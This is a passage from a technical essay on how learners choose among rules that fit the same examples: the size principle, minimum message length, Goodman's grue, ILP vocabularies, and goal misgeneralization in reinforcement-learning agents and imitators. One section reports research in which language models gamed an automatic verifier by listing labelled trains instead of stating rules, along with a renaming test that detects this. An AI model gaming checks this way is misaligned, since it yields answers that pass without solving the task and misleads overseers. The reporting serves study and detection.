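With a mixture of positive and negative examples, the constant in the bound is 1.51 instead of 2.33. For 100 examples, the bound is 11.5% with positive examples alone and 10.7% with the mixture, so negative examples make little difference to the guarantee. The proof assumes that the target covers at most half of the possible cases and that the examples are drawn at random from it. It also assumes that the learner's prior matches the distribution from which the teacher's rule is drawn. Muggleton calls this last assumption "more worrying" and leaves open what happens when the two differ.

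To test the theory, Muggleton added the method to Progol, an ILP system. It estimates a rule's generality by generating random cases and counting how many the rule covers. The three tasks were to classify animals, recognise illegal positions in a chess endgame, and learn a small English grammar, with 5 to 1,280 examples. Learning from positive examples alone took fewer examples than learning from a mixture of positive and negative ones on the animals and the grammar, but more on the chess positions. Accuracy stayed above the theoretical minimum in every task.

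Narrow targets can be learnable from very little data. *Hypothesising an Algorithm from One Example* (2024), a lecture by Muggleton, includes a program that reverses a word and capitalises it, learned from the single pair "alice" and "ECILA". The lecture also shows that the expected error after one example is at most 4.66 times the target's generality, so accuracy should be at least 95% for a target that covers 1% of cases. However, a rule that selects nothing would be 99% accurate on the same target, which is better than the bound guarantees. For `coin`, which covers 20% of the objects, the bound allows an error of 93%.

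### How people generalise

Tenenbaum tested the size principle on people with a number game. Eight participants saw numbers that an imaginary computer program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept other numbers up to 100. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for numbers such as 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1 depending on whether it was a power of two, even though "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" fit those four examples just as well.

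The change follows from how many numbers fit each rule. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so one example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour it by about 4,800 to 1. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple mathematical rule fitted, and the ratings fell with distance from the examples. Many intervals of similar size contain those four numbers, so no single interval stands out.

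Tenenbaum's model, which averages the predictions of all the rules weighted by their probabilities, accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that always used the smallest, most specific rule that fit the examples accounted for only 47%.

Averaging would also make the coin learner change its predictions more gradually. After three demonstrations, a learner that averages over the four rules in the table gives the coin on the left about a 50% chance of being a target and the gem on the right about 5%. The coin's chance drops to 29% after four demonstrations and 0.2% after ten. The learner still ends up with the spurious restriction, but its probabilities show its uncertainty along the way.

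Language models have also played the number game, and they hedged less between rules than people do. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an older OpenAI model. After seeing one example, it seldom accepted any other number. Of the Bayesian variants they tried, the one that ignored the prior and chose whichever rule made the examples most probable matched o1-mini's answers best and people's answers worst.

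Newer models can err in the other direction. *CogGym* (2026) includes an item with the numbers 15, 39 and 35, where only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely to belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs because it is odd. There are 25 numbers from 15 to 39 and 50 odd numbers up to 100, so the size principle alone favours the interval over the odd numbers by 8 to 1. The researchers picked this item because the models disagreed sharply with people, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

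### Paying for coverage in bits

Ruben Sharma and three colleagues built the size principle into a cost function for ILP in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*. Minimum message length (MML) imagines a sender who transmits the examples in two parts, first a rule and then the examples in a code that makes use of the rule. The best rule is the one with the shortest total message:

$$C(h,E) = -\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 P(E\mid h).$$

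The simple MDL cost, by contrast, charges nothing for covering objects that never appear among the examples.

In the worked example, the possible cases are the numbers 0 to 9. The learner knows that 2 and 5 are positive and 3 is negative, and the candidate rule is "prime numbers". Stating the rule takes 12.1 bits: 2 to name the predicate `prime`, 6.5 to give the rule's reliability, and 3.6 to give the number of examples it covers. Stating the examples takes another 5.4 bits. All three are among the four primes below ten, so specifying which three takes only 2 bits. The other 3.4 bits give their labels, including the one the rule gets wrong. The whole message is 17.5 bits long.

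The examples would take more bits to specify under a broader rule. In the coin case, picking out three objects takes 17.3 bits from all 100 objects, 14.3 from the 50 rightmost ones, 10.2 from the 20 coins, and only 5.8 from the 8 objects with all three properties. Rare predicates take more bits to name, which counts against narrower rules, but the sender names a predicate only once and saves bits on every example. This preference for common predicates improved accuracy by 6.6 percentage points when there was one training example, and made no significant difference with more.

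Sharma and colleagues compared the balanced accuracy of MML with that of the simple MDL cost. In three of the comparisons, they actually searched for rules, using an approximation of the MML cost. MML scored 9.2 points higher than MDL when all the training examples were positive and 25.9 points higher when they were all negative. The hypothesis with the lowest MDL cost accepts everything when there are only positive examples and is empty when there are only negative ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50% in both cases. On standard tasks without noise, which have both kinds of example, the difference between MML and MDL was not significant.

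In the other experiments, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each task instead of running such a search, then selected the program that each cost function ranked best. This procedure produced MML's 6.8-point advantage with a single training example and another finding of no significant difference on 30 standard tasks. These experiments show how well each function ranks a given set of programs, but a learner that constructs its own programs could find much better or much worse ones.

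### Where the examples come from

The size principle depends on strong sampling, meaning that the examples are drawn from the objects the rule covers. Under weak sampling, objects turn up for reasons unrelated to the rule, and someone then says whether each is a target. Because the rule had no influence on which objects turned up, a narrow rule gains no advantage, and all rules that fit the examples keep their initial odds relative to one another.

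Without negative examples, a coin learner that assumes weak sampling would keep the ratios in the top row of the table, however often the demonstrator repeated the same scene. `coin` would stay 16 to 1 ahead of the rule with three conditions, tied with `rightmost`, and 4 to 1 behind `target(X).`.

Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), propose a mixture. If there are $M$ possible objects and a rule covers $N$ of them, each example that the rule covers has the probability

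$$(1-\theta)\frac{1}{M} + \theta\frac{1}{N}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the probability that an example is strongly sampled. They illustrate the need for caution with someone who tries four beers in Australia and finds that all contain about 4.5% alcohol. Two are the same brand, and bars there tend to serve similar beers, so the drinker has much less evidence than four independent samples would give. A Belgian beer at 8.5% should therefore not be very surprising. In their experiments, most people's judgments fitted some mixture of the two kinds of sampling, but the proportions varied widely from person to person.

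A sceptical learner of this kind still makes the error in the coin example, but later. The rule with three conditions overtakes `coin` at the fourth demonstration with $\theta = 0.5$ and at the seventh with $\theta = 0.1$. Under the formula, each example is partly informative about the rule's limits, so enough identical examples will always outweigh the prior.

If strong sampling held, the problem would seldom arise. Eight of the 20 coins are yellow and on the far right, so the chance that four random coins would all be of this kind is $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%. The learner would soon see another kind of coin and eliminate the restriction. The learner goes wrong when the demonstrator's surroundings keep the other coins out of the recording, perhaps because someone stores the yellow coins on a shelf at the right end of the room and locks the rest away.

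People take such explanations into account. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked 225 participants to imagine a robot collecting rocks on another planet. Every rock it found was small and contained a valuable substance. One group learned that the robot's claw could hold only small rocks, and the other that the robot had chosen rocks by detecting the substance. Both groups saw the same rocks and rated how likely larger ones were to contain the substance. After two rocks, their answers hardly differed. After six, those who knew about the claw were more willing to expect the substance in large rocks, since the claw explained why no large ones had appeared. The difference was greater after twelve. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle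 more often when told explicitly that sampling was strong, but even then not consistently.

A learner can make the same correction by counting only the objects that could have appeared. If the only coins within reach are the 8 yellow ones on the right, then `coin` and the rule with three conditions both cover 8 available objects. Each demonstration is therefore equally likely under both rules, and `coin` keeps its 16 to 1 lead even after hundreds of demonstrations. This correction requires the learner to know what was within reach, which a list of chosen objects doesn't include.

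A recording of the whole scene does include it. Each coin scene contains two objects. `coin`, `rightmost` and the rule with three conditions each cover only the object the demonstrator chose, so they give that choice a probability of 1. `target(X).` covers both objects and gives the choice a probability of $1/2$. After three scenes, its likelihood is $1/8$ of theirs, which turns its 4 to 1 lead over `coin` into a 2 to 1 deficit. The ignored objects count against `target(X).` even if the learner doesn't assume that the demonstrator would have refused them.

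This correction also removes the evidence against `rightmost`. The 15.6 to 1 advantage for `coin` depended on the demonstrator being free to choose from all 100 objects. In scenes where the only coin is also the rightmost object, the two rules are tied again.

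## How the learner's vocabulary decides which rule looks simple

When the demonstrations are equally likely under two rules, a learner that weighs likelihood against length can only choose by length. The rules `coin` and `rightmost` are also the same length, two literals each, but only because someone gave the learner a predicate for each. With different predicates, the same two rules can differ greatly in length.

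### A learner with no predicate for coins

Suppose the background knowledge doesn't contain `coin`. It describes objects as `round`, `metal` and `small` instead, and still has `yellow` and `rightmost`. Suppose also that the three objects the demonstrator ignored are a large metal plate, a key and a wooden button. The plate is round and metal, the key is metal and small, and the button is round and small. The learner then needs all three conditions to separate the coins from the rest:

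```
target(X) :- round(X), metal(X), small(X).
```

The intended rule now has four literals, while the `yellow` and `rightmost` rules still have two each. A learner that returns the shortest rule, such as Popper, will pick one of these spurious rules no matter how many scenes of this kind it sees.

Now add one line to the background knowledge:

```
coin(X) :- round(X), metal(X), small(X).
```

The intended rule shrinks to `target(X) :- coin(X)`, and the three-way tie returns. The demonstrations haven't changed, and the rule selects the same objects as before. The definition's four literals are now in the background knowledge, which Popper's cost function doesn't count. A designer can also make a competing rule longer. If the learner gets coordinates instead of `rightmost`, it has to express "rightmost" by comparing positions, which takes extra literals and removes that rule from the tie.

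The vocabulary also affects how much evidence the learner needs. Suppose a learner chooses the rule with the lowest score, where the score is errors plus length. The demonstrator walks to a silver coin on the left and ignores a yellow lamp on the right, which raises the scores of `rightmost` and `yellow` from 2 to 4. If the vocabulary includes `coin`, the intended rule scores 2, so the learner chooses it after this one scene. Without `coin`, the intended rule scores 4 and only ties with the other two, so the learner needs another such scene.

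A 1994 contest shows how loosely a program's length can track the true rule. Donald Michie and colleagues labelled 20 trains as eastbound or westbound using a rule they called Theory X, and invited people to find the smallest program that gave the same labels. Turney's *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming* lists how much various features of a train added to a program's size. Describing a car as elliptical added 2 units, because a predicate for it existed. Saying that a car had a peaked roof added 4, because the program had to look up the roof in the car's description.

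Theory X had a size of 19. The winning program, found by exhaustive search, had a size of 16 and agreed with Theory X on only 80% of 100 new trains. Four other entries were the same size as Theory X. One of them, Turney's own, agreed with it on 90% of the new trains, and the other three agreed on 50%, no better than guessing.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from the 1950s, gave a general argument that examples can't settle which vocabulary to use. Choose some time $t$, and suppose that every emerald examined before $t$ is green. Goodman introduces the predicate "grue":

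$$x \text{ is grue} \iff (x \text{ is examined before } t \text{ and green}) \text{ or } (x \text{ is not examined before } t \text{ and is blue}).$$

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses conflict about every emerald first examined after $t$, which will be blue if all emeralds are grue. With a suitable predicate, the same observations can support any prediction.

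It is tempting to reply that grue is more complicated than green, since its definition mentions a time. Goodman answers that this depends on where we start. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before $t$ if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" that needs the longer definition:

$$x \text{ is green} \iff (x \text{ is examined before } t \text{ and grue}) \text{ or } (x \text{ is not examined before } t \text{ and is bleen}).$$

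Each vocabulary can be defined in terms of the other, and the definitions have the same form, so neither their length nor their mention of a time shows which vocabulary is right.

We can do the same to the coin learner. Let `cem` apply to coins in the three demonstration scenes and to gems in every other scene. A learner with this predicate can state `target(X) :- cem(X)` in two literals. The rule fits all the examples and leads the learner to the gem in the test scene.

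Goodman's own solution relies on the history of our language. People have made many predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. A programmer who supplies `coin` and never thinks of `cem` in effect follows this rule. But Goodman allows for conflicts in which neither hypothesis overrides the other, and then we may project neither. "Coin" and "rightmost" are both ordinary words with long histories, so entrenchment rules out `cem` without clearly settling the choice between the other two. Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that entrenchment is inadequate even as an answer to Goodman's own riddle.

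David Lewis placed the difference in the world instead of in our habits. On this view some properties, such as mass and charge, are natural, and others, such as grue, are arbitrary groupings. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, suggests reading Lewis as holding that we can rationally project a natural property without earlier evidence that it is a good one to project. Lewis also uses naturalness to measure simplicity. In his theory of laws, as Sider summarises it, the laws of nature are the regularities that follow from the system that best balances strength and simplicity, with simplicity measured in a language whose predicates all stand for perfectly natural properties.

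Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, objects that green is complicated in the language of physics too. Roughly, an object is green if the light it emits or reflects peaks near a wavelength of 540 nanometres. But emission and reflection can differ, as in a red LED that looks white when it is off, so the definition also needs a clause about normal conditions.

The same objection is stronger for coins. Whether something is a coin depends on facts about mints and money as well as its shape and metal, while `rightmost` depends only on positions. If we measured both rules in the vocabulary of physics, the spurious `rightmost` rule would be far shorter.

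### How much a change of language can matter

A theorem from the 1960s, due to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, limits how much the choice of language can change a description's length. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ in the programming language $U$. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

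$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is the invariance theorem. It holds because we can put an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, in front of the shortest program for $x$ in $V$. The result is a program in $U$ that produces $x$ and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, so $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on $x$.

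In the coin example, the definition of `coin` serves as the interpreter. A learner that can write its own definitions can adapt any program that uses `coin` to a vocabulary without it by adding the four-literal definition at the start. Removing `coin` from the vocabulary therefore adds at most four literals to the program.

If the shortest description of the data takes millions of bits, a constant of a few thousand hardly matters. But the choice between two short rules depends on small differences. If `coin` is 10 bits shorter than `rightmost` in one language, the theorem allows `coin` to be up to $2c - 10$ bits longer in another. A designer can make any rule the shortest by building a one-symbol name for it into the language. In the coin scenes, a constant of four literals is enough to reverse a preference, since the rules are only two to four literals long.

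More examples overcome the constant only if they favour one of the rules. When the demonstrator chose freely among 100 objects, each demonstration was 2.5 times as likely under `coin` as under `rightmost`, which gives about 1.3 bits of evidence for `coin`. If `coin` is 20 bits longer than `rightmost` in the learner's vocabulary, the learner needs 16 demonstrations to make up the difference. If it is 1,000 bits longer, the learner needs 757. In scenes where the only coin is also the rightmost object, demonstrations don't favour either rule, so the learner keeps the preference its vocabulary gave it, however many it sees.

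### How ILP systems set the vocabulary

The background knowledge supplies the predicates, but a designer usually has to restrict how the learner combines them. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) gives an example with only eight predicates, including `odd`, `head` and `tail`. With a limit of four literals and four variables per rule, the learner can still form more than 3.18 million different rules, and a hypothesis can be any set of them.

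The commonest restriction is a list of mode declarations, which determine the predicates that a rule may contain and how it may use them. For the coin learner, a designer might write:

```
modeh(1, target(+object)).
modeb(1, coin(+object)).
modeb(2, next_to(+object,-object)).
modeb(1, colour(+object,#colour)).
```

`modeh` is for the head of a rule and `modeb` for the body. The number limits how often the predicate may occur in one rule. A `+` marks a place for a variable that the rule has already introduced, a `-` allows a new variable, and a `#` requires a specific value such as `yellow`. `object` and `colour` are types, which stop the learner from putting a colour where an object belongs.

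With these declarations, the learner can express "a yellow coin" or "something next to a coin". It can't express "something between two coins", because `coin` may occur only once in a rule. Nor can it express the `rightmost` rule, because that predicate isn't in the list. Leaving out `coin` would also exclude the intended rule.

Metarules restrict the form of a rule instead of its predicates. A metarule is a template with blanks for the predicates, such as

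```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

If the learner fills in `grandparent` for `P` and `parent` for `Q` and `R`, it defines a grandparent as a parent's parent. Some rules fit none of the templates. Cropper and Dumančić point out that without a template for rules that call themselves, a learner can't find a program for the last letter of a word of any length, even if it has every predicate it needs. Suppose the coin learner's only template were `P(X) :- Q(X)`, and its vocabulary had `round`, `metal` and `small` but not `coin`. It couldn't express the intended rule, but `rightmost` would still fit perfectly.

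A language that excludes the right rule can still contain a good approximation to it. In the train contest, Theory X and the winning program were both recursive, meaning that they called themselves. Turney's learner couldn't write recursive programs, but it still came closer to Theory X than the winner did.

Some restrictions come from the background knowledge. Cropper and colleagues delete rules that can't be part of a lowest-cost hypothesis, whatever the examples are. No number is both odd and even, so their system removes every rule that requires a number to be both. It also removes rules that contain both `odd` and `int`, because every odd number is an integer and the extra condition only adds length. They prove that these deletions never remove a lowest-cost hypothesis. In one case, ten seconds of this preparation cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

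However, the background knowledge may contain coincidences. Every coin in the three coin scenes is yellow, so `yellow` looks as redundant next to `coin` as `int` does next to `odd`. The method would therefore delete `target(X) :- coin(X), yellow(X)` before the learner saw an example, even if the demonstrator wants only yellow coins and this is the intended rule. The proof still holds, because `coin` alone fits the demonstrations and makes a shorter rule.

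A learner can also extend its own vocabulary, which researchers call predicate invention. In Cropper and Dumančić's example, defining a grandparent using only `mother` and `father` takes four rules, one for each combination, with 12 literals in total. If the learner invents a predicate for "mother or father", the definition needs only seven literals. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) counts an invention as useful when it makes the solution shorter than any solution without it.

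By this standard, inventing `coin` isn't useful for a single task. The definition takes four literals and the rule that uses it takes two, for a total of six, while the direct rule takes four. For three tasks that all involve coins, the total is 10 literals with the invention and 12 without. If the learner keeps the definition, each new task about coins takes only two more literals, and `coin` ties with `rightmost` again. Cropper and Dumančić describe a learner that added its solutions and invented predicates to its background knowledge as it worked through 17 string-editing tasks. It did much better than a learner that started afresh on each task. The effect resembles entrenchment, since rules become shorter when they reuse ideas from earlier rules.

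### Rules that name individuals

If the language allows the names of objects, the learner can simply repeat its examples:

```
target(a1).    target(a2).    target(a3).
```

This list fits the demonstrations perfectly and applies to nothing else. It has three literals, so it is longer than the `coin` rule but shorter than the rule with `round`, `metal` and `small`. A list takes one literal for each positive example, so it is shorter than any rule with more literals than there are positive examples. An ILP user can prevent such lists by not allowing object names in rules. That is harder with a language model, because it can output any text.

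Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models 1,000 tasks about trains. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels the trains as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores the model's answers, listed the labelled trains instead of stating a rule. GPT-5 mini answered one task with `eastbound(train0)`, `eastbound(train1)` and so on up to `train9`. GPT-5 gave a disguised list, in which a train was eastbound if it contained one of several cars identified by name. A program that checks answers only against the labels accepts both.

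To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but keep attributes such as `red` and `short`, then check the model's original answer against the renamed task. The rule "has a red car" still gives the right labels, but `eastbound(train0)` now refers to a train that doesn't exist. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original task but fails on the renamed one.

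Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano, a small model, produced 368 of them, while the full GPT-5 produced only four. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The models trained without automatic checking produced none. However, Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open OLMo-3 models that were trained with automatic checking also produced none. A related model, OLMo-3.1, had more of this training and produced 13.

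A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the checker is responsible. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, one with a checker that tested only the labels and the other with a checker that applied the renaming test. With the label checker, the model's scores under the two checkers rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the model scored about 3.5 points higher (out of 10) on labels alone than on the renaming test. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The experiment used one run per checker on a fairly small model, and all the results come from a single benchmark of train problems, so Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other kinds of reasoning.

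### Which spurious rules survive renaming

The renaming test requires only that an answer not depend on what the objects are called. This requirement is an inductive bias that a designer can state before seeing any demonstrations and without knowing which rule is right. The training experiment suggests that it can change what a model learns.

But `rightmost` also survives renaming. If `a1` becomes `k7`, the background knowledge lists `k7` as the rightmost object, and the rule still selects it. All seven conjunctions that fit the coin scenes pass the test, as do all 64 rules in the unrestricted language, because they mention only properties. Renaming therefore eliminates the list but does not settle the choice between coins and position.

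Properties can also identify individual objects. Suppose the background knowledge records each object's weight, and `a1` is the only one that weighs 7.31 grams. A rule that selects objects of that weight picks out `a1` just as its name would, and it passes the test because the weight doesn't change. Goodman had already seen this difficulty. We can replace any term for an individual with a predicate that applies to exactly the same things, and "all emeralds are grue" doesn't name any individual. Forbidding every hypothesis equivalent to one that contains a name would exclude too much, because "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

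The test can also reject an intended rule. If Anna teaches a robot to fetch one particular mug, the right rule refers to that specific mug. The choice of which names to change therefore reflects a belief about the task. Helff and colleagues changed the names of trains and cars but not of colours, which suits tasks whose rules concern attributes. If they had also swapped the colours, the rule "has a red car" would have failed.

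A designer could eliminate `rightmost` and keep `coin` by requiring the learner to choose the same object when the scene is mirrored left to right. But if the demonstrator wants whatever is furthest to the right, this requirement eliminates the intended rule. To impose it safely, the designer must already know that position doesn't matter to the demonstrator, and the three coin scenes can't show that.

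## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents and imitators

A person writes down a symbolic learner's preferences, in a cost function or a list of predicates. A neural network's preferences instead arise from its architecture, training algorithm and training data, so researchers have to infer them. They usually train a network on data that fit several goals and then test it where those goals conflict.

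### CoinRun and its variants

The first experiments of this kind on goals, from 2021 and 2022, used small agents in video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues altered the game so that the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and trained agents by reinforcement learning. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't memorise a route. When the coin later appeared in random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

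In training, "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" had all earned the same reward in every level, just as `coin` and `rightmost` both fit the three coin scenes. To distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", Langosco and colleagues put in an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving to the right. The critic, a component of the training algorithm that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, so the agent and the critic had learned different spurious goals.

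Another variant tested colour against shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that are met more often, and collecting keys fits the second description.

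A symbolic learner that requires a perfect fit would eliminate `rightmost` after one level with the coin elsewhere. The networks changed more gradually. Their failure rate fell sharply once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and it fell further as that percentage increased. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top-right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

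Shah and colleagues report a similar case. Their agent was rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields for protection from monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, although training had never rewarded it for collecting them. A network can therefore learn a goal that is inconsistent with its training rewards, if pursuing that goal loses it little reward in training.

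Success rates can hide goal misgeneralization, because an agent that runs to the right will often pick up a coin on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

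Armstrong and colleagues then used an algorithm that compares training images with unlabelled images from 50 new levels. It produced two reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a picture of each and chose the coin. After further training on that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check why it produced those two candidates and not others, such as reaching the wall.

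A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it minimises the agent's largest expected regret, which is its shortfall from the best achievable reward. Levels that expose a wrong goal can determine the largest regret even if they are too rare to affect the average reward much. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest regret.

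### An agent that follows its partner

Shah and colleagues found another case in an existing agent that was not designed to demonstrate the problem. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D landscape in an order that changed with each episode. It was rewarded for each correct sphere and penalised for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

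Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But in training, following the partner had always led to the correct spheres, so "visit the correct spheres" and "follow the partner" had always required the same actions.

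They also found the pattern in a language model that learned only from examples in its prompt. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model's part was to ask for their values and then give the answer. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was $6+2$, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fit both "ask for each unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, which should have ruled out the second rule.

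Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and they point out that such examples give little information about how often it happens in practice.

### Confusing the causes of an action

An imitator can also go wrong about what made the demonstrator act. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its input is an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Two rules fit the recordings almost equally well:

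```
brake(T) :- pedestrian_ahead(T).
brake(T) :- brake_light_on(T).
```

Here `T` is a moment in the recording. The light is an effect of braking, but a network that only predicts actions can't distinguish effects from causes. On the road, the light comes on only when the car is already braking, so a clone that relies on the light doesn't start to brake. Another clone, whose input excludes the dashboard, drives well. The first clone's failure is called causal confusion because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. A typical symptom is that the learner performs worse when given more information.

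To test this, de Haan and colleagues used two control tasks and three Atari games. One set of clones also saw the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. The other set saw random noise in place of the number, or the images without the symbol. Both sets had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations. The clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other clones but played worse.

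The same thing happens without an artificial clue. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) in a realistic video game. A network that was given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that wasn't, but it drove about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common version, which it calls the copycat problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The recording is a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "accelerate". A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes, but when it drives the car itself, it never sets off. A symbolic learner that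 minimises errors plus rule length could make the same choice. On one recording, repeating the last action makes only one error, so it scores better than the rule about the light if that rule is at least two literals longer.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can recover past actions from its observations. In six simulated robot tasks, they trained clones on pairs of consecutive observations and measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in every task. On the humanoid task, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

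Most of the failures in these imitation experiments are losses of capability, such as a robot that never moves. They are still evidence about which rule a network extracts from demonstrations, because the copying rule fits the recordings well but behaves differently from the intended rule once the network is in use. They are weaker evidence that imitators acquire coherent wrong goals, while Gopher's needless questions are a closer example of such a goal.

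### A shortcut that solves the training problem

Researchers have proposed many remedies for causal confusion, each usually aimed at one version of it. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of the human demonstrator's gaze to direct a network's attention to the relevant parts of the image, and acknowledges that it isn't designed for the copycat problem. The robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) observes that nobody has shown that any of the specific fixes transfers to another version. It also cites researchers who blame covariate shift rather than causal confusion, and considers the problem unsolved under either name.

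In their own case, a small network called the residual head learns to correct a large pretrained robot policy that stays fixed. When the robot errs, a human operator takes over. If the policy proposed the action $a_b$ and the operator performed $a_h$, the head learns to output $a_h - a_b$. Guo and colleagues prove that giving the head $a_b$ as an input defeats the purpose, even though $a_b$ is the action it is correcting.

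Let $x$ stand for the images and the robot's state. For any policy $f(a_b, x)$ that imitates the operator directly, there is a correction

$$\Delta(a_b, x) = f(a_b, x) - a_b,$$

and adding this correction to $a_b$ gives exactly $f(a_b, x)$. Every possible correction matches one such policy, and the two have the same training error. So the best correction is simply the best direct imitation of the operator, with $a_b$ subtracted so that it cancels when the robot adds it back. The head discards the large policy's work and tries to learn the whole task. In the brake-light case, recordings of the moments before braking count against the spurious rule. Here the shortcut is an exact solution to the training problem, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

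A perfect imitation of the operator would be fine, so the theorem doesn't imply that the robot will behave badly. The harm arises because a small head can't learn the whole task from a few takeovers. Leaving out $a_b$ helps by making the shortcut hard to learn. The shortcut is still possible in principle, because the fixed policy computes $a_b$ largely from the same images and a large enough head could reconstruct it.

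An experiment with a simulated task, placing a soft pad on a target, supports this. The fixed policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a correction head that received only the size of the proposed movement raised the success rate to 95.0%, while a head that received the proposed action itself, and so had the shortcut, lowered it to 40.0%. Both heads improved how well the pad covered the target, from 39.3% with the fixed policy to 50.9% with the shortcut and 80.4% without it.

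### Which features networks prefer

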